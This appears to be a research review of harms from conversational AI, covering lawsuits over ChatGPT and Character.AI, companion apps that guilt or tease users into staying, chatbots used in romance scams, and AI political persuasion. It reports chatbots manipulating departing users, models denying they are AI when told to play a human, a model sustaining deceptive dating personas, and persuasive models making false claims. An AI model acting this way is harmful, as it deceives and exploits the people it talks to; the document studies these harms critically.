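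The researchers saw only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it to Claude. Their classifier also made mistakes. Rates for ChatGPT or companion apps could be quite different.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

People who say ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of private suits, and Cheng and colleagues cite news coverage of one from August 2025 over a teenager's suicide. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue the company. These cases are separate from the suits against companion apps.

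On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of "pretending to be their fake friend". Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*).

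The published evidence supports some parts of these allegations better than others. OpenAI has acknowledged that it trained on users' approval and released a sycophantic model despite its testers' doubts. But its account describes a mistake that it reversed within days, not a plan to exploit anyone. The research shows that chatbots sometimes reinforce delusions, but it can't establish that ChatGPT caused a particular death or attack. A court would need evidence about the conversations of the person involved and the rest of their life.

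OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it. Those figures describe typical users rather than the unusual ones in the lawsuits.

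## Companion apps that discourage users from leaving

Companion apps sell the relationship itself, so their makers have an even stronger reason than OpenAI to keep a conversation going. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. Five of them often tried to make the user feel guilty, pressured them to stay or offered a teaser. In experiments, these replies kept people chatting a little longer but didn't make them enjoy it more.

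### The audit of 1,200 farewells

Many people say goodbye to software, even though they don't have to. De Freitas and colleagues searched chat logs for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". They found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a well-being app. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A farewell is a useful signal to an app because the user is about to leave but is still reading.

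GPT-4o played the user in the audit, according to the working paper's description of its method. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and the researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. The paper's abstract nevertheless refers to "1,200 real farewells", and Tangermann repeats the phrase in *Harvard Research Finds That AI Is Emotionally Manipulating You*.

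Two of the researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
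| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carrying on with the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics. PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. The published average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

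The average also depends on a broad definition of manipulation. The most common type was a remark like "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might say to a dinner guest. Replies that pleaded with users or restrained them followed at most 13% of all farewells on the five apps, which is still a lot after only four messages with a new user. The audit can't show what the same apps write to someone who has talked to them every night for a year.

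### Staying longer without enjoying it more

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments, publishing their analysis plans in advance. The samples total 3,458 American adults, although the abstract gives 3,300. In the first experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie. The software then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with a randomly chosen message, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines, and people could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

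The table shows what they did next. Its last column comes from a separate experiment in which 1,137 people read the farewell exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
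| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's best-known figure, an increase in messages of up to 14 times, comes from the "one more thing" line. The ratio is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The line gained Jessie about three extra messages and 82 seconds. That is a small intrusion on one evening, but a daily user could encounter it hundreds of times a year.

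Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity statistically explained part of the teaser's effect. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words that all five tactics produced, but not the extra time, perhaps because annoyed people wrote short retorts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase. The analysis relies on correlations, and people gave the ratings after deciding whether to stay.

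The second experiment, with 1,160 people, supports the explanation better because it compared only the teaser and the neutral goodbye. The teaser raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100, while enjoyment stayed at about 57 in both groups. Kirk and colleagues had found a similar pattern over a month, when many people grew sadder about leaving a chatbot even as they came to like it less.

In the same experiment, the teaser worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so it seems to need very little rapport. Guilt may need more, because a stranger's plea is easy to ignore. Neither experiment tested pleas from a companion someone had confided in for months.

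Even so, some people were polite to Jessie. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered a manipulative line. The participant was polite in 43% of them, objected in 15%, and repeated that they wanted to leave in 75%. One person told the chatbot, "you're going to stop existing lol", while another reassured it, when it pleaded, that it had been "more than enough".

The participants were paid and said goodbye because the software prompted them to, and some may have taken Jessie's reply as part of the task. Someone closing an app to catch a bus would probably be harder to delay. The experiments show that a chatbot can delay people without increasing their enjoyment. They didn't measure whether this left anyone worse off, but El-Sayed and colleagues would count it as a process harm either way.

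### The business incentive

Companion apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and paid extras. Advertising revenue grows with time spent in the app, and heavier users are more likely to keep paying. De Freitas said in the Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) that companies that make money from engagement are "tempted to leverage" the moment when a user says goodbye.

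Some tactics could hurt a company more than they help it. Compared with a neutral goodbye, restraint raised people's intent to quit by 28 points, and emotional neglect raised it by 24. Both also made people more inclined to warn others about the app and to think its maker deserved to be sued. After the first experiment, participants on Reddit compared Jessie to possessive former partners.

People rated the teaser as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to quit, complain or blame the company. The most effective message was therefore also the least risky for the business. In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas calls tactics that people don't notice "particularly pernicious" and suggests that regulators decide which tactics are acceptable. New York already bans such behaviour toward minors. Customer complaints would probably push companies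 from crude pleading toward teasers.

People who notice the manipulation have some protection against it. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research for a public talk, reports that curiosity does less to keep people chatting when they think the chatbot is trying to manipulate them.

Flourish is the best evidence that a companion app can do without these tactics. It gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate under these test conditions was almost certainly below 2%. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company that commits itself to a social purpose as well as profit, and it sold no premium extras at the time. But its business model may not be the reason, because Flourish also offers a single wellness companion rather than a cast of role-play characters. Chai, which carried advertisements, had the lowest rate of the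 other five apps. Replika, which was not among the apps with advertisements, had more than twice that rate. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of the business model from that of other differences between the apps.

### Designed or learned

De Freitas and colleagues do not determine how the manipulative replies arise or whether the apps' designers know how common these replies are. A developer could ask for them in a system prompt. Training could also produce them without anyone asking. For example, a simulated therapist chatbot built by Williams and colleagues learned from user ratings to encourage harmful habits.

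A third possibility is that the models are imitating their training data, which includes fiction and online chat where characters beg others to stay or block the door. The audit's example of restraint includes an action written between asterisks, *grabs you by the arm*, which is a convention of online role-play. Users write most of Character.AI's characters, and some want a jealous boyfriend. The audit's coding scheme did not account for whether a line suited the character, so the audit may have counted some fiction as manipulation.

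The mix of tactics suggests imitation more than careful optimisation. Premature exit and emotional neglect were the most common tactics in the apps but the least effective in the experiment. The teaser was the most effective, yet it appeared after only about 6% of farewells on the five apps. A system trained to delay departures should have used it far more often. This evidence is weak, because guilt may work better on attached users than it did on strangers in the experiment, and training for engagement could reward a clingy manner without making each line as effective as possible.

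Even if nobody wrote the pleading lines, a company that knows its chatbots produce them and changes nothing has chosen to keep them. PolyBuzz and Character.AI both offer large casts of characters, but PolyBuzz's rate was more than twice Character.AI's, so the operator's choice of model, instructions and filters probably matters. An operator could instruct its chatbots to accept a goodbye, then rerun the audit to see whether they do.

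The companies have said little in reply. Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not answer WIRED's questions for its article *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*. A Character.AI spokesperson said the company had not reviewed the research and welcomed working with regulators. Replika's spokesperson said its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages breaks, and that the company would review the paper's methods and examples. Replika users can close the app whenever they like, but that doesn't explain why its chatbots objected to nearly a third of the farewells.

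### Lawsuits against Character.AI

The lawsuits against Character.AI concern much graver harm than a delayed goodbye. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, which she blamed on his relationship with its chatbots. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not the Harvard researcher). The founders had just returned to Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026).

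The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, and that the app was not a product under product-liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, as Moen (2026) recounts in *ai chatbot lawsuits*. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product where the claims arose from its defects, such as a lack of age checks, rather than from ideas or expressions within it.

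That distinction would be hard to apply to a manipulative farewell. A company could call the plea expression because it is made of words, but a customer could argue that an app that generates pleas whenever people try to leave has a design fault. No court decided the question in Garcia's case, because the parties agreed to a settlement in January 2026. The court record does not give the terms. Garcia and three other families ended their suits in October 2026 and cannot sue again over the same claims. By late October 2026, Moen had found no court ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

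The settlements therefore neither prove nor disprove that the chatbots caused these deaths, since either side may settle to avoid a trial even when its own position is strong.

A separate suit by Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, notes that the conversations date from 2025 and that the company has since added safety measures. He could not reproduce the behaviour. In November 2025, Character.AI also stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

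Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), its statement to users, attributes this to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Besides facing lawsuits, the company had struggled to earn revenue. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in 2023, but the winning bid for its platform at auction was just over $32 million. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites a consultancy's forecast that the market for AI companions will reach about $141 billion by 2030, but holding people's attention has not reliably made companion apps profitable. This may make the remaining companies more eager to make money from users' attention.

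### Regulators and Replika

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025. The authority had ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023. It found that, at the time of that order, Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and no working age check. Luka later added age checks, but the authority found them deficient. The fine was for privacy and child protection failures, so it sets no rule about how affectionate or clingy a chatbot may be.

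In January 2025, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate Replika. They alleged that Replika's maker, Luka, marketed the app deceptively and designed it to foster emotional dependence. In September 2025, the commission ordered seven companies, including the maker of Character.AI but not Luka, to explain how they make money from engagement and protect young users of companion chatbots. The orders did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

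### When the companion changes or disappears

Users of a companion app can also lose a companion they want to keep. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. Users described companions that had turned cold overnight, and De Freitas and colleagues refer to "grief-like responses". Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

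The grief is evidence of strong attachment, though forum posts can't show how many users felt it. If a company decides that a behaviour is unsafe, removing it may hurt the people most attached to it. A summary on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, describes an MIT Media Lab analysis of posts from five online communities, including those for Replika and Character.AI. The analysis found that distress depended less on the technical change than on how users interpreted it. Many users thought of their companion as separate from the company and the model that ran it. Advance notice and an honest explanation might therefore make a necessary change less distressing, but the analysis tested neither.

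Character.AI's users risked losing their companions when the company entered bankruptcy. It told them the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward, and it pointed them to sources of support. The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, is an investment vehicle formed in November 2026 (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026). The News International (2026) reports that the sale covers 21 million user accounts and that state regulators are pushing back. Character.AI says the new owner will uphold its safety standards. A Delaware court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December 2026.

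## Chatbots in romance scams

The warmth that keeps users engaged with a subscription chatbot can also help criminals win trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studies romance-baiting (often called "pig butchering"), a fraud in which scammers befriend or court someone by text for weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. Scam gangs already use chatbots to write and translate their messages. In a small experiment, people trusted an AI more than a human following the same general plan.

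### How the scam works

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook, workers contact large numbers of strangers, often through dating apps or texts that seem meant for someone else. They look for people who have money, seem lonely and reply quickly, and they drop everyone else. They then move promising targets to an encrypted messaging app, where the dating site can no longer monitor the conversation.

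In the Line stage, a worker builds trust by chatting with the target every day for weeks or months, sharing an invented life story and gradually mentioning success with investments. In the Sinker stage, a senior specialist takes over and leads the victim to a fraudulent trading platform. The platform displays false profits, and the gang often lets the victim withdraw a little real money as proof. When the victim later tries to withdraw more, the platform demands fees or reports an error. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

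Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in these operations. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had been trafficked, and the other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 13% managed the business, handled the Sinker, laundered money and ran the technology.

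The study's abstract gives the 87% as a figure for scam labour in general, but the breakdown comes from that one operation, so the share may differ elsewhere. The division of work seems common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers from one stage to the next. Most of the labour therefore goes into scripted, friendly text conversation, which companion chatbots already produce.

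### How scam groups use language models

From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it mainly to improve the tone of their messages, translate them and draft replies based on the earlier conversation. A minority described trials in which one worker used a model to keep up several conversations at once. Nobody reported a gang that had automated the whole Line. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

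AI companies have since found more automated operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted them, then human workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation and pressed them for payments. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a second network, in Cambodia, that used dating personas to lead people into fraudulent cryptocurrency and gold trading. Its staff also used ChatGPT to record workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts, so some of the scammers were probably victims themselves. Based on the scammers' own messages, OpenAI estimates that each network dealt with hundreds of targets.

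Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest known case. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, although about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas running on Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 per person. The studio hired real people for tasks Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls. It charged users to keep chatting, so this was not romance-baiting in the strict sense, but it shows that AI can do the work of the Line with thousands of people at once.

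The cost obstacle may also be disappearing. Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, had AI agents attempt entire romance scams on simulated dating, social media and email sites. They estimate that mid-sized open-weight models could cut the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. According to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026), the researchers ran 19 models ten times each. All 21 runs that reached a request for a bank transfer used open-weight models, at an average model cost of about 20 cents. However, the researchers programmed the simulated targets to comply. Real people hesitate, ask questions and stop replying, so a real scam would need many more messages for each success.

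Francis and colleagues conclude that the safeguards of leading closed models are robust against such scams. This seems to conflict with the dating-app case, in which Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The results probably differ because the simulated agents had to ask for money themselves, while Claude only had to flirt. According to the insiders, gangs leave the Sinker to skilled humans, so a closed model might never be asked to do the part of the scam it would refuse.

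### Reported losses

Americans reported more than $20 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). This included $8.6 billion from investment fraud and $929 million from confidence and romance scams. Romance-baiting belongs to both categories, so neither figure measures it well. KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* reports that romance scam losses rose 38% in a year.

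The FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of almost $893 million (Security Boulevard, *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List*, 2026). Investment scams made up more than $632 million of those losses (Chowdhury, *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*, 2026). AI-related losses were only about 4% of the total, but the true share is probably higher because victims usually can't tell whether a scammer used a chatbot to draft or translate messages. The figures also can't show how much the same criminals would have stolen without AI.

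In Britain, romance scams reported to Lloyds Banking Group rose by 24% in the year to August 2026, and by 59% among people aged 18 to 24 (SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026)). People over 65 still accounted for 55% of the money lost.

### A week with a human and an AI

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build the kind of trust a scammer needs. They recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each, without knowing that one was an AI. Of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study, 22 finished.

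The human partners were university employees with six hours of training. The AI partner ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extra software that gave it a memory and made the look and timing of its messages more like a person's. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

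Participants trusted the AI more on a combined score from several questionnaires (p = 0.007). The advantage was clearest for emotional trust and weaker for reliability, where it could have been due to chance. Participants also complied with the AI's request more often (46% vs. 18%). One called the AI's company "almost addictive". Another said it "made me feel heard and understood", a feeling that De Freitas and colleagues think explains how companions relieve loneliness.

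A sample of 22 can support the finding on trust because each person rated both partners, which removes much of the effect of some people being more trusting than others. The result on compliance is weaker. The percentages correspond to ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all four also installed the AI's app, at least 0.07 if any did not, and 0.18 if none did. The true compliance rates are also very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human.

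The study has other problems that a larger sample would not solve. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may simply have preferred the productivity app. The AI's plan also called for it to mention, two days before the request, helping a friend with the app. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants may have complied because they trusted the university.

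The AI was built to restart conversations that had gone quiet, and participants sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from constant attention rather than from what it said, though a scammer would benefit either way.

The human partners also lacked the months of practice that real scammers have, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than professionals. The 46% figure is for installing a free app, which is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Participants had also agreed to keep talking, whereas many real targets never answer the first message. But real gangs choose lonely people and can spend months on them, so a week with university volunteers may understate the danger to the people most at risk.

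When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because most participants who became suspicious during the week had decided their partner was human. One had asked whether the partner was using AI and believed the answer.

### Why message filters missed the scam

Developers can run each message through a moderation filter, a program that looks for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters on 250 romance-baiting conversations written by GPT-4.1, each covering a week of the Hook and the Line. Experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the conversations. The table shows the share of conversations in which each filter flagged at least one message.

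| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The study reports that the filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged almost a fifth of them, but the researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake. For example, the filter classified an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

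OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive or toxic language, so they unsurprisingly missed every kind of scam. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands, but a friendly conversation has no such language to detect.

Bayes' rule shows why a better filter of the same kind would not help much. After reading a message, the odds that a conversation is a scam are

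new odds = old odds × P(message | scam) / P(message | real relationship)

If a kind message is equally likely in a scam and in a genuine conversation, it doesn't change the odds that the conversation is a scam, so a filter that reads such messages one at a time can't use them to detect one. The harm comes from the sender's hidden purpose and the later request for money, and the test conversations ended before that request. Anthropic found the same problem in its dating-app case, where the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app.

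### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

A rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI would help only if scammers' chatbots followed it. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human, then asked them in several ways whether they were AI. In 300 attempts, none said they were. Developers could train newer models to answer honestly, but a gang could retrain an open-weight model to lie. The rule would also not cover the most common use that insiders described, in which a human worker sends text that a chatbot has drafted.

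Gressel and colleagues suggest that users give their chat partner small tasks that people do better than language models, such as counting or spatial puzzles. Such tests will probably stop working as models improve. A video call doesn't reliably show who the partner is either, because the dating-app studio hired real people for calls and scam gangs use face-swapping software.

Some victims also stay attached despite their doubts. *She knew he wasn't real. She was in love with him anyway* (Linderman, 2026) describes Jean Booth, who waited for a boyfriend she had never met or spoken to on the phone. Part of her knew he would not come. When he didn't, he apologized and asked for money again. Her case doesn't show how common this is, but it suggests that a warning can fail to protect victims even when they believe it.

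### Looking at whole conversations

Gressel and colleagues recommend software that follows a conversation over time and looks for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investments. This makes more sense than judging single messages, but the software would have to read many private conversations and be very accurate. Suppose one in a thousand long conversations is a scam, and a detector catches 90% of scams while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 900 scams and flag 9,990 innocent conversations, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

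A company can reduce false alarms by looking at the account as well as individual conversations. An ordinary user of a companion app does not run thousands of dating profiles or keep records of how much money to take from each person. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company looks for patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions".

No single company sees the entire scam, however. The dating site sees the first contact, the model's provider sees the drafts and the bank sees the payment. Companies therefore need to share what they know. A lead from WhatsApp, for example, prompted OpenAI to investigate the Cambodian network that promoted fraudulent cryptocurrency and gold trading. When a gang runs an open-weight model itself, there is no provider to share information. Capability thresholds don't solve this problem, because the scam needs only ordinary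 friendliness from the model.

### Checking the payment

A bank can question or delay a suspicious transfer without knowing whether the victim's new friend is a person, an AI or both. Emptying one's savings and borrowing heavily to pay a new recipient is also a much clearer warning sign than a kind message, which could be part of an ordinary relationship. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes Simon, a widower who lost $800,000 within months to someone he met online and was left owing $185,000 that he had borrowed.

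An economics paper by Xieyu Yin and Fenghua Wen, quoted by SmarterArticles, argues that trust "can attract fraud when it delays verification". A compulsory check at the bank happens even when the victim sees no need for one. Making banks share fraud losses would give them a reason to check carefully, but Mendoza and colleagues found that the United States lags behind some other countries in holding financial and social media companies responsible.

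Payment checks look like the most promising of these defences, although none of this research measured how many romance-baiting losses they prevent. But victims authorise the payments themselves and may insist on going ahead, especially if they have already withdrawn some apparent profits. Much of the money also moves in cryptocurrency, so the best chance to stop it may be when it leaves the victim's bank for an exchange.

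Banks would be less likely to notice a business like the dating-app network, which sold users small top-ups to keep chatting. App stores are better placed to catch such a business, but the studio designed its apps to hide their outside payment system while Apple and Google reviewed them.

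## Political persuasion, manipulation and gaslighting at scale

Swaying a whole population takes a small change in millions of people, whereas a romance scammer makes money by persuading a few people to hand over a lot. Experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions in a single conversation, mostly by supplying large numbers of factual claims, some of them false. But when a chatbot quietly argued a political point during eight weeks of ordinary use, its users' views barely changed.

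### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiments. The 76,977 participants, all UK adults, each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which ran for two to ten rounds of messages and lasted nine minutes on average.

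Participants who talked to a model moved about 9 points towards its position in the average condition, and nearly 12 with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to a model persuaded people 41% to 52% more than reading a short message by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) summarises a study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, that tested chatbots during real election campaigns. In an experiment with about 2,300 participants two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved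 opposition voters by about 10 points.

Americans may have been harder to move because they already knew both candidates well. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about a third of the American effect remained after a month, which would leave little more than one point. Even so, the initial 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of campaign advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020.

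*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared how much chatbots and a campaign video raised Americans' support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. A chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points and the video by 13.5. But the chatbot may not have been more persuasive per minute, because the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chat ran to seven exchanges and over 600 words from the chatbot.

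### Facts compared with rapport

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the models and their instructions to find out what made the models persuasive. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to their persuasive effect.

| Change | Extra persuasion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different post-training | +3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | +2.3 |
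| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | +1.6 |
| Information about the user's views or background | +0.4 |

Personalisation, the feature many people feared most, had the smallest effect. Choosing among drafts (second row) raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This matters for misuse because a group with little money could build a persuasive chatbot without any company's safeguards.

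The instruction to use facts was one of eight strategies, two of which resemble rapport-building. In deep canvassing, the persuader listens without judgement and draws out the other person's experiences. In moral reframing, the persuader fits the argument to the listener's values. Both worked significantly worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

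That is a correlation, but later experiments came closer to testing the cause. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models won by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and researched them for about eight hours. Coaching the debaters to compete against the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. A debater took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word message, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to a debater's length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12 and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

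Slowing the AI down also made people feel less understood, so the experiment did not vary facts alone. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, compared with 7 for feeling understood. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or reflective listening did no better than those who relied on facts, but the persuaders had chosen their own approaches and may have picked whatever suited them.

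Instructions to use facts don't help every model. Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction had no overall benefit and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 points to 13.

Rapport may still be useful to a persuader. These conversations were between strangers and lasted minutes, so a bond had little time to form. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge in the debater study that relationships can make a message unusually effective. Rapport may help earlier, by giving someone a reason to keep talking to a chatbot.

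### The cost in accuracy

Automated checks rated 81% of the models' claims in the UK experiments as accurate, but accuracy was lower in the most persuasive settings. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people who opposed its position by 26.5 points, making 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

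The persuasion doesn't seem to come from the false claims. A version of Llama told to make things up was no more persuasive than the version told to use real information. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, suspects that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones. In the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

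Listeners' suspicion offers little protection against false claims. In the debater study, people were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). This makes manipulation hard to tell from rational persuasion. A polite message full of statistics looks like an appeal to reason, but if a third of the statistics are wrong, it misrepresents the evidence, which El-Sayed and colleagues count as manipulation.

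### From opinions to actions

A campaign also needs people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 UK adults to support real petitions. Signing required a name and an email address. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

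In the second experiment, instructing the model to give information about the issue produced one of the largest changes in opinion but the smallest increase in signing, 16.2 points. A combined strategy produced the largest increase, 23.7 points. It let the model draw on emotion, anticipated regret, a plan for when and how to act, and small commitments that lead to larger ones. Salespeople and scammers use some of these methods. Still, all eight strategies increased signing, and the differences between them were modest.

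The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, so a chatbot could help a campaign mobilise its supporters without changing anyone's mind.

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared AI with professional fundraisers in the final experiment of the debater study. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. When the researchers offered participants another £1 some months later, neither type of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

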